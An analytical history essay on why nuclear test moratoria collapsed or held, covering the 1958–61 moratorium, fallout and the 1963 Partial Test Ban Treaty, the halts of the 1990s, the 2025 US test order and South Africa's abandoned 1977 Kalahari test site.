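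US intelligence analysts set out the likely Soviet motives within days, in the *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. They thought Soviet commanders had several military reasons to test, the most urgent probably being to develop missile defences. They also thought the Soviet leaders had spent the spring expecting the Americans to resume first, which would have freed the Soviets to test and left the United States with the blame. When the Americans had not resumed by July or August, the Soviet leaders had to decide whether to resume first.

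Powerful people on both sides wanted to test, and the moratorium probably lasted as long as it did because neither government wanted to be seen ending it. In 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for new American tests (*Time*, *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*). In July 1961 Bundy outlined a plan under which Kennedy might quietly authorise preparations for tests in 1962 or later (*Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1961). On 31 July the US embassy in Moscow suggested that a dramatic appeal for an atmospheric and underwater ban could limit the damage to America's reputation if it resumed testing (*Telegram 356 from Moscow*).

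The crisis over West Berlin explains the date better than military interest, which had been there all along. The analysts noted that Moscow had already tried an air show, a bigger defence budget and a halt to troop cuts, and that none of these had moved the West. Nuclear tests were a more forceful threat. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over his plan for a German peace treaty, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, while Kennedy's White House called the crisis a pretext. The White House's charge has some merit, because the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites "for many months" before it made the final decision, probably in late July.

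Those preparations didn't break any commitment, since the three governments had promised only not to test. They explain why the collapse was so lopsided better than why it happened. A country that is ready can test two days after announcing it will, while its rival needs months to mount a comparable programme.

The lack of a treaty can't fully explain why the 1958 moratorium collapsed, because the moratoria that the major powers declared in the 1990s have lasted for decades without a comprehensive treaty in force. A treaty would still have made the exit slower and more embarrassing. The PTBT, for example, requires members to give three months' notice before withdrawing. In 1961 the Soviet Union had a military reason to test, faced a crisis in which testing looked useful, and was bound only by a conditional promise.

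### Fallout becomes a political problem

American scientists expected their 1954 Castle Bravo test in the Pacific to yield about 8 megatons. It yielded 15 and spread life-threatening fallout over about 5,000 square miles. The United States had to evacuate Marshall Islanders, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crew member's death. That year India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and the Japanese parliament called for a ban on testing, Johnson writes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*.

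Much of the later concern was about strontium-90, a radioactive fission product with a half-life of 28 years. It is chemically similar to calcium, so it ends up in bones and teeth. American children got most of theirs from cow's milk. In St. Louis, a committee of scientists asked families for their children's baby teeth, which keep a permanent record of the strontium in a child's diet while the teeth were forming. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) reports that the committee collected more than 250,000 teeth.

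Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* reports strontium-90 levels in picocuries per gram of calcium (a picocurie is about two atomic decays a minute). The average was 0.45 for children born in 1952–54, 2.19 for those born in 1956 and 3.46 for those born in 1958. It peaked in late 1963 and early 1964, at 10.6 in incisors and 14.6 in molars.

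The Appendix credits the survey with persuading Kennedy to sign the treaty, but the dates make this hard to believe. Children start to lose their baby teeth at around six, so the teeth with the highest readings reached the laboratory years after 1963. The survey's first large paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (*Science*, 1961), covered 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. Most of the children who lost them must have been born by the early 1950s, when strontium-90 levels were still low. Collecting the teeth may have done more for the campaign than the measurements did, because it got so many parents thinking about fallout.

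Nobody knew how much harm these amounts did. Rosenthal, writing some years after the treaty, still called the biological effects unknown. Burr and Montford cite a tentative US government estimate from 2001 that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. *Preserving the Nuclear Testing Taboo* (Kimball, 2021) cites a 1991 study that estimated nearly half a million such deaths worldwide by 2000.

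The political effect of fallout is easier to see. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, campaigned for a test ban. In April 1958 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that the country could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. Fallout gave people far from any test site a personal reason to object. But their objection was to atmospheric tests, and a government could answer it by testing underground.

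### The argument over inspections

The three powers spent most of the years from 1958 to 1963 trying to ban underground tests as well, but with the seismographs of the time, scientists often could not distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States proposed sending inspectors to a sample of the unidentified tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. That figure came from a plan to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors there, which implies about a hundred a year.

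The Soviet Union usually offered three on-site inspections a year. It withdrew that offer in late 1961, but a year later Khrushchev hinted that he could accept two or three again. The Americans also lowered their demand. They treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work, but they never reached that agreement.

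Part of the American demand rested on a mistake. The Geneva experts had judged how well underground tests could be detected largely from a single explosion, as an American official recalled in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*. In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States carried out several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded from the new data that earthquakes resembling small explosions were much more common than the experts had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. Soviet negotiators rightly rejected the figures. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

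Better seismology probably would not have saved the comprehensive ban. Eisenhower liked inspections partly because they would get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Even a deal on five or six visits would still have needed approval from the US Senate, where conservative Republicans wanted a system with no gaps.

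### A treaty that needed no inspectors

The Americans had been suggesting a way around the deadlock for years. In February 1960, Eisenhower proposed ending tests in "all the environments that can now be effectively controlled" (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from their own territory by sampling the radioactive debris carried by the wind. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, had pointed out in 1958 that tests in deep space would be hard to detect, but the main dispute was always over underground tests.

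Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. By then, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments into wanting some kind of agreement. Secret messages between the leaders helped, as did a conciliatory speech Kennedy gave in June, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed on a text that month.

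Both governments also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. He worried most about China, while the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China. Some of Kennedy's advisers realised that a new nuclear state could develop its weapons by testing underground, but they thought the treaty was "worth a try".

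*Fragile Consensus* (Horschig 2025) credits public opposition with pushing governments into the treaty. That seems about half right. Fallout made the atmosphere the obvious place to start, and years of campaigning helped win the Senate vote, 80 to 19. But public opposition doesn't explain the timing, since the outcry over Castle Bravo began nine years before the treaty.

The American military was another obstacle. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. They accepted the partial ban once the White House had agreed to their conditions on testing and monitoring. It is hard to imagine them accepting a ban that included underground tests.

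### Testing moves underground

These totals come from adding up Fedchenko's yearly figures. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Country | Atmospheric, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
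| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The treaty's three original members set off 593 nuclear explosions up to the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards. Their average rose from about 31 a year in 1945–63 to about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped testing. The Soviet Union changed its testing methods most, having tested underground only twice before 1964. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even furthered the arms race by making underground testing routine.

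The treaty did much better as a public health measure. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* (Froidevaux and Haldimann, 2008) describes a steep rise in airborne fallout from 1950 to 1963 and an exponential decline afterwards. It attributes the decline to the treaty, radioactive decay and absorption by living things and soil. In St. Louis, strontium-90 in milk dropped from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 to about 9 by 1967. Decay alone would have removed about 7% in three years. Most of the drop came from old debris leaving the air and food supply while far less new debris arrived.

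The level in milk then stayed around 9 for several years. Rosenthal took this as a sign that fresh strontium was still entering the environment. French and Chinese tests are a likely source, although strontium already in the soil could also have kept reaching the cows.

The United Nations describes the fallout from a fully contained underground test as negligible, but some underground tests leaked gas and debris. UNSCEAR says such leaks were infrequent, whereas the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* says that many underground explosions vented. Both can be true, because there were more than 1,500 underground tests.

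The treaty lasted mainly because it let its members keep most of what they wanted from testing. Underground tests cost more, but a weapons designer could still use them to find out whether a warhead worked. The moratorium had banned underground tests too, so pressure from the laboratories and the military grew every month it continued. (For an AI developer that gives up publishing weights, hosting the model might be an alternative comparable to underground testing.) It also helped that each of the three original parties could be confident of noticing if another resumed atmospheric testing. A government that did so would have had to explain the fallout to its own voters and allies when it could have tested underground.

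### France and China stay out

More than a hundred countries joined the treaty, but France and China regarded it as superpower hypocrisy and never signed. The United States and the Soviet Union had already run hundreds of atmospheric tests, and they were proposing to ban such tests just as other countries were starting their own. The treaty failed to stop China, which exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing in Moscow.

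China tested in the atmosphere 23 times, the last in 1980. It had been learning to test underground since 1969, and it continued underground tests until 1996. Johnson attributes the halt in atmospheric testing to growing pressure from the treaty's members, but that pressure had already existed for 16 years by 1980.

France's atmospheric tests after 1963 all took place in the South Pacific, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice. In June the court told France to avoid tests that would drop fallout on the two countries while it considered the case. France replied that the court had no jurisdiction and kept testing, with six atmospheric tests in 1973 and nine in 1974, its highest number in any year. From 1975 it tested only underground, 147 times in all, before it finished in 1996.

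Johnson links the end of French atmospheric testing to the lawsuit. The timing fits, since French officials announced the move underground while the case was still open. But the court's order had not prevented any tests, and France had an alternative, having already carried out 13 underground tests in the 1960s. Outside pressure probably determined when France stopped testing in the atmosphere, but it did not get France to stop testing altogether. Australia and New Zealand had mostly been complaining about the fallout.

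In December 1974 the court dismissed the case without deciding whether atmospheric testing was lawful. It did so because France had publicly declared that it would stop, and the court considered these declarations legally binding even though nobody had signed anything. The promises behind the 1958 moratorium would have had trouble meeting that standard, because each had a time limit or a condition.

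## What has kept the major powers from testing since the 1990s?

Each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test between 1990 and 1996. The halt has lasted for three decades, even though the treaty that would make it permanent has never entered into force. The most convincing explanation for the United States and Russia is that they had already tested so often that they could maintain their warheads without further tests, and a new round would mostly help their rivals. This explanation fits China poorly, because it stopped after 45 tests and had more to gain from continuing. China's restraint seems to owe more to diplomacy and reputation, though outsiders know little about how its leaders decided.

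### How the halts followed one another

The totals in this table come from the Arms Control Association. The British figure includes 24 joint tests with the United States in Nevada, which the American figure excludes.

| Country | Tests | Last acknowledged test | How the halt began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 | Gorbachev declared a moratorium in October 1991 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Britain lost the use of the Nevada site in October 1992 |
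| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | Congress passed a moratorium, which became law in October 1992 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Mitterrand suspended tests in April 1992; Chirac resumed them in 1995 and ended them in 1996 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | China declared a moratorium the day after its last test |

The Soviet Union had tried stopping on its own before, when Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium in August 1985. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The second attempt went better because the Cold War was ending and people in both countries were pushing for a halt.

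The push to end testing was strongest in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its tests. After radioactive gas escaped from underground tests at Semipalatinsk in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov organised a protest movement, named Nevada-Semipalatinsk in solidarity with campaigners at the American site. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk took place in October 1989. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991, days after a failed coup had weakened the government in Moscow, and in October Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium. The Arms Control Association calls the protests an important catalyst. Because of them, the Soviet Union lost its main test site, but it could have gone on testing at its other site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

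American campaigners used the Soviet halt to press Congress for a matching one. In September 1992 both houses attached a moratorium to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush objected but signed the bill because it funded other things. He promised to get the moratorium repealed, but lost the election a month later. The last American test, Divider, took place on 23 September. A joint test with Britain, Icecap, was nearly ready but never took place.

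The law stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more, mostly to make warheads safer, and then prohibited them after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President Bill Clinton never used the allowance. In July 1993 he extended the moratorium on the condition that nobody else tested. China tested that October, and he extended it again anyway. The promises of 1958–61 had similar conditions, which governments treated as permission to resume testing. Clinton had a valid excuse to resume and didn't use it, which suggests that he saw little to gain from testing. The legal prohibition lapsed when India tested in 1998, so American restraint has been presidential policy since then.

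France and China stopped later and less willingly. Jacques Chirac became president of France in May 1995 and announced a final series of up to eight tests, to finish a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations. People boycotted French wine and rioted in Tahiti. France carried out six of the tests, the last in January 1996. China kept testing until July 1996. IPPNW recounts that the two countries' demands for final tests strained the CTBT negotiations, which had begun in January 1994. The tests may also have helped the treaty, since both governments had the data they wanted by the time it opened for signature, and both signed that day.

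### What the old tests were worth

Earlier tests have shown that existing warheads work, so a government that just wants to keep them only has to find out whether ageing has changed them. The United States has data from 1,054 tests for comparison, including joint tests, and this is the main reason American officials give for not needing more. Brandon Williams, President Trump's choice to head the NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads, told senators in 2025 that the country had collected more test data than any other and said, "I would not advise … testing."

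The programme that uses this data is called stockpile stewardship. Every year, technicians take a sample of warheads apart and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. Subcritical experiments provide new data on how plutonium behaves under pressure, while lasers and X-ray machines recreate other parts of an explosion. Supercomputers then simulate the whole weapon, and scientists check the simulations against records of old tests. If a part has aged badly, engineers replace it. The laboratory directors report every year on whether any problem requires a nuclear test, and so far none has.

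The United States did not give up testing to save money. Stewardship cost about $4.5 billion a year in the 1990s, and the NNSA's whole weapons budget had reached about $19 billion by 2024, though much of that pays for new parts and factories. An instrumented underground test would cost several hundred million dollars, according to the Arms Control Association.

Stewardship also cannot explain why the United States stopped testing in 1992, when the programme hardly existed. Its role in the early years was partly political. When Clinton decided in August 1995 to seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, he also promised to fund stewardship and to leave the treaty if the laboratories could no longer vouch for an essential warhead. The deal resembled the one that won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1963. By the 2010s stewardship had become a reason for restraint in itself. Horschig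 argues that the United States now assesses its weapons more effectively than it did when it tested them. She also thinks Russia's computers and laboratory experiments are good enough to maintain its arsenal.

Data from past tests is less useful for new weapons. A 2012 study for the National Academy of Sciences, quoted by the Arms Control Association, found that even experienced states would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before they could deploy new strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had tested. Some American conservatives want to test for this reason, and Horschig cites two of them. Christian Whiton, a former State Department adviser, wants tests of the W93 and the B61-13, two warheads in the American modernisation programme. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, thinks testing is necessary for "reliability and safety". O'Brien's argument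 is hard to reconcile with the laboratories' yearly reports. Whiton's argument depends on how far a new warhead departs from tested designs, and the United States has so far avoided the problem by staying close to them.

Governments also test nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to data. In May 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed a "rapid test" to put pressure on Russia and China in arms control talks, the *Washington Post* reported. They would have learned little from it. A president who wants to frighten a rival won't be deterred because the laboratories already have all the data they need, so something else has to prevent that kind of test.

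### Who would gain from a new round?

A country learns much less from its thousandth test than from its fiftieth, so if everyone resumed testing, the countries with the fewest tests would benefit most. The specialists whose warning Losey reported reasoned this way, and added that adversaries could use their own tests to intimidate others. The Arms Control Association expects that if the United States tested, Russia would too, North Korea probably would, and China and India might.

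China could gain a lot from more testing, since it has carried out only about one test for every 23 American ones. Horschig writes that more tests could give it proven new warhead designs, more reliable warheads for missiles that carry several at once, and better nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons. India and North Korea have even less testing experience. Tests would help them move from simple fission bombs to "boosted" ones, in which a little fusion fuel increases the yield, and then to compact thermonuclear warheads.

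Russian statements give this explanation some support. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia should be ready to test if the United States did, and Russian officials have repeatedly said that Russia would not test first. American officials therefore have good reason to expect Russia to respond to any American test with its own. Horschig doubts that Russia wants to test at all. She notes that Russia's nuclear threats intensify when its advances in Ukraine slow, and she interprets them mainly as an attempt to deter Western support for Ukraine.

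Fear of a new round of testing explains American restraint today better than it explains the original halt. China tested seven times between Clinton's 1993 extension of the American moratorium and its own moratorium, and the United States did not respond in kind. Nor does this fear explain China's restraint. If China would gain the most from a new round, it should welcome one, and it could probably start one by testing. Either China's leaders valued the data less than outsiders suppose or something else held them back. The Cox Report, a 1999 congressional investigation, alleged that China had obtained American warhead designs, and Horschig suggests that this may have reduced its need for tests.

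### The bargain of 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a limited period. The nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent extension, since the treaty keeps most other countries from getting the bomb. That gave the countries without nuclear weapons bargaining power, and a test ban was one of their main demands. The treaty's preamble, from 1968, includes the aim of ending all nuclear tests "for all time".

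They extended the treaty permanently that May and adopted a programme of action that included finishing the CTBT by 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, describes the commitment to a test ban as the basis on which states agreed to the extension. The programme gave the negotiators in Geneva a deadline, and according to IPPNW, their talks made serious progress only after the extension.

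This largely explains why a treaty appeared in 1996 and why France and China chose to stop testing that year. Both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and wanted it to last. But they also treated the deadline as a last chance to test. China tested within days of the conference's end, and Chirac announced a series of French tests a month later.

The bargain has less force now. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty permanently, and they cannot undo that without leaving it. They can complain at the review conferences, held about every five years, and the conferences in 2000 and 2010 reaffirmed support for the test ban. The most recent one ended badly, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) indicates.

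### Protesters, voters and legislators

Domestic opposition did more to start the halts in testing than to prolong them. Without the Kazakh protests, Gorbachev would have had a weaker reason to stop in 1991, and without Congress, Bush would have continued testing in 1992. Opponents had a rare opportunity in both cases, because the Soviet state was collapsing in 1991, and American legislators could hardly cite a Soviet threat in 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was observing a moratorium.

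Opposition to nuclear testing is still strong in the United States. A University of Maryland survey in 2024 found that 75% of Americans supported the global moratorium. In May 2025 Nevada's legislature voted unanimously to keep it, and members of Congress introduced bills to block testing within days of Trump's order that October. Polls like this are weak evidence of how much people care, though, since hardly anyone under 40 remembers an American test. Public opinion also has much less influence on the governments of Russia and China, and it didn't stop France in 1995, when Chirac went ahead with tests despite protests at home and abroad.

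### Reputation and the chance of being caught

Governments accused of testing almost always deny it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that Russia, China and Pakistan all rejected Trump's 2025 accusations. None of them claimed a right to test, although Pakistan has never signed the CTBT. India opposed the treaty during the negotiations but declared a moratorium after its own tests in 1998. Even Trump presented testing as a response to other countries, saying "With others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so," according to Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing* (2025). Leaders who feel they have to justify an act in this way evidently expect others to disapprove.

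It is harder to tell how much disapproval would matter if a major power badly wanted to test. Most states that respect the norm have other reasons not to test, and North Korea, which had a strong reason to test, did so six times. One would also expect a government that tested in secret to deny it. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia "probably" was not keeping to zero yield. When a reporter pressed him, he said only that Russia had the capability, and Russia called the charge a provocation. If Russia did carry out tiny explosions, or China did so at Lop Nur, the norm would have led them to limit the size of their tests and hide the evidence, but it would not have stopped them from testing.

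Detection supports the other explanations for restraint, because rivals, allies and angry voters can respond only to a test they know about. The monitoring network would almost certainly catch the multi-kiloton tests that a new strategic weapon requires, so a government cannot get the most valuable data in secret and has to accept whatever follows when others find out. If nothing followed, detection would deter nobody. France and China announced their last tests themselves, and an American president who wanted to show resolve would want the whole world to notice.

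### How a treaty restrains before it is in force

The US Senate voted on the CTBT on 13 October 1999. Forty-eight senators supported it, 19 short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. According to the Arms Control Association, the short, partisan debate centred on stewardship, which was still unproven, and the monitoring network, which was still incomplete. The Council on Foreign Relations says opponents also thought the treaty would make it harder to modernise the arsenal and that adversaries would cheat. These were reasonable worries in 1999. Stewardship and the monitoring network have since done better than their designers expected, but no president has asked the Senate to vote again. Barack Obama promised to do so in 2009, but his party lost six Senate seats in the 2010 elections and he used his political capital on a different arms treaty. Trump's first administration declined to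 seek ratification and pledged not to test unless the safety or effectiveness of the arsenal required it.

The vote did not cancel Clinton's signature. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A nuclear test would defeat the purpose of a test ban. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states said so in a joint statement in September 2016, which the UN Security Council noted in Resolution 2310 that month.

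To end this duty, a government only has to announce that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. For states that have ratified, Article 18 applies only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and the CTBT is still not in force after 30 years. Yet no signatory has announced that it is leaving the CTBT. When the United States explained its vote at the UN in October 2025, it said that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, which leaves its signature in place.

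The treaty also has a working organisation, the CTBTO, which has collected data around the clock for decades. Its members fund it, including the United States under both Republican and Democratic presidents. With this data, a country that tests has to face evidence from a neutral body as well as accusations from a rival. Governments also hold a conference every two years on bringing the treaty into force. They have held 14 since 1999, and the Arms Control Association complains that the conferences have become pro forma.

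All five powers have also had declared moratoria on testing since they signed the test ban treaty in 1996, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that American defence reviews repeated the pledge in 2018 under Donald Trump and in 2022 under Joe Biden. A government can easily make or drop such a pledge, but repeating it gives other governments, its own legislators and its own officials something to quote back at it.

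Russia's withdrawal of its ratification is a useful case for judging how much these commitments matter. Putin raised the idea in October 2023 and signed the law on 2 November. He presented it as a matter of parity with the United States and repeated that Russia would not test unless Washington did. Very little changed in practice. Russia kept its signature, and with it the duty under Article 18, and its monitoring stations stayed in the network. It had not been bound by the treaty's full terms anyway, since no country is. But Russia was able to take back its 2000 ratification to make a point, and the treaty now needs one more ratification than before. China also says it is waiting for the United States, so both countries now have an excuse for not ratifying until the US Senate does.

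### The order to test "on an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025, about an hour before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump posted that because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He said the process would begin immediately. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called testing a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked.

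Nobody was sure what Trump had ordered in his post. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, thought it probably referred to missiles and other delivery systems. Russia had just tested new ones, and the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads. Four days later Madhani (2025) reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had ruled out nuclear explosions and was planning "system tests" of a weapon's other parts. But Trump told the television programme *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were testing secretly and that the United States would test too. A White House official later said that no option had been ruled out.

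By early 2026 a third reading had become more common. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who accused China over Lop Nur, said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. The Hoover Institution takes this to mean that American tests would be of similar size, and therefore very small. Such tests would break the zero-yield rule, but the monitoring network might not detect them. They would also be of little use. According to the Arms Control Association, the smallest ones could at most validate a simple fission device with a yield of tens of tons, which no advanced nuclear state needs.

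The reaction abroad was quick. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the test ban, with 174 countries in favour and four abstaining. In early November Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. The specialists had expected a new round of testing to begin this way. Lederer reported that in August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even contemplating a resumption was dangerous.

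The United States has not carried out a test so far. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards one that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Trump has not repeated his threat. The apparent lack of preparation is stronger evidence of restraint than the absence of a test, which the United States could not have carried out quickly. The NNSA's 2017 plans allow six to ten months for a simple test with waivers and 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one. The Arms Control Association puts the minimum at 18 months.

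Some officials have tried to address the suspicion behind the order. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. A chain reaction releases a burst of neutrons, so a nearby detector could show whether an experiment had produced one. In October 2026 Kimball again urged the nuclear powers to work on such measures. The closest anyone has come to them is the informal talks between the United States and China about visiting each other's sites.

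### Which explanations fit best

The ranking below is a judgement about what has kept the moratorium going since 1996. Domestic opposition and the 1995 bargain would be near the top in a ranking for the years when the halts began.

| Rank | Explanation | Fits best | Fits worst | Depends on having tested heavily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little left to learn | United States, Russia | China; new designs; tests meant as a show of force | Yes |
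| 2 | Rivals would gain more | United States since the 2000s | China, which would gain | Yes |
| 3 | Reputation and the norm | China, India | North Korea; secret tests | No |
| 4 | Stockpile stewardship | United States, France after 1996 | The halts of 1991–92 | Mostly, since old tests calibrate the simulations |
| 5 | The 1995 bargain | France and China in 1996 | The decades since | No |
| 6 | Domestic opposition | Soviet Union in 1991, United States in 1992 | China; Russia today | Partly, since people protested against tests they had lived with |
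| 7 | Near-certain detection | Large tests that a state would want to hide | Tests a state announces | No |

Detection ranks last because it alone gives a government no reason to refrain from testing, but the second and third explanations would be much weaker without it. The order of the top two is debatable. Both stem from the huge American lead in test data, and the events of 2025–26 don't show which matters more, because officials who opposed testing said both that the United States didn't need it and that other countries would benefit.

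The explanations that depend on past testing are strongest for the United States and the Soviet Union, which carried out about 85% of all known tests. Testing had become much less useful to them, and the moratorium preserved their lead over everyone else. China is the best evidence that a state will also stop testing when it still has a lot to learn, but that evidence is only as reliable as China's denial that it tested at Lop Nur in 2020.

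## What happened to states that tested, or were seen preparing to?

Satellites detected South Africa preparing a nuclear test in 1977 and India in 1995, but neither went ahead. Diplomatic pressure probably helped, but less than people often suppose, because neither government was about to order a test. In 1998 India hid its preparations and tested, and Pakistan followed. Both faced penalties for a few years. North Korea has faced much heavier penalties for its tests and still has nuclear weapons. The major powers did not resume testing in response to any of these tests.

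### The Kalahari shafts, 1977

On 30 July 1977, a Soviet satellite passed over Vastrap, a military range in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and photographed what looked like a nuclear test site. A second satellite observed the site a week later, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999). South Africa had drilled two shafts there, each less than a metre wide. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the programme for the IAEA after it ended, gives their depths as 391 and 215 metres in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020).

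The Soviet Union was supporting South Africa's enemies in the Angolan war, so it left the diplomacy with South Africa to others. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that on 6 August 1977 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked President Jimmy Carter for "energetic efforts" to prevent the emergence of a new nuclear state. Moscow also warned Britain, France and West Germany. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reports that an American satellite soon confirmed the activity at the test site.

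The Americans decided to act before they were certain. On 13 August, Farley (1977) proposed in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* that the US ambassador warn South Africa within two days and that France then join the United States in asking to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation. This was a serious threat because the United States and France were South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, and a French consortium had just won the contract for its first two power reactors. To let South Africa save face, Farley proposed that it could dismantle the site without admitting its purpose, provided that it promised not to test, opened its nuclear plants to inspectors and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

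South Africa insisted that its programme was peaceful. This did not reassure American officials, because India had said the same about the device it exploded in 1974. On 19 August the ambassador passed on Carter's warning that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for US-South African relations, according to the archive summary of *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (Vance, 1977). Four days later Carter raised the matter at a press conference.

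A South African participant told Kelley that the work at Vastrap ended after a small aeroplane, possibly the American ambassador's, flew over the site. By the next evening the team had orders to leave. They took the site apart overnight and buried much of the equipment in case foreign inspectors came. Kelley dates this to September, while Barletta and Ellington say the test was planned for August.

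The effect of the pressure is easy to overstate. The team was preparing a rehearsal with a device containing depleted uranium, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The real test, planned for 1978, would have slipped by a year or more even if no satellite had seen the shafts, because South Africa's enrichment plant delivered its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium only in January 1978 and had not made enough for a device until November 1979. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* nevertheless credits the discovery with preventing the real test as well.

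South Africa never tested, but it built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. In August 1977, US intelligence agencies had judged that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. Eight months after the discovery, the interagency memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* said that analysts were "still far from certain" what South Africa was doing.

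South Africa's later restraint also fitted its own plans. In April 1978 its government adopted a three-stage strategy. It would first neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If the country came under serious threat, it would privately tell powers such as the United States, hoping they would step in. It would consider a test, to make its capability public, only if that failed. In 1988 workers put up a building over one of the test shafts to check whether the shaft was still usable. When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1993, their hosts said the building was a garage and had placed a stand for draining engine oil over the hole.

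The strategy suited Washington too. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that the United States tried and failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, then made deals with them to prevent tests and other overt nuclear steps. Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes these deals as informal understandings in which Washington ignored the weapons as long as the states did not test them. A state could keep its bomb under such a deal, so a promise not to test is much easier to obtain than disarmament.

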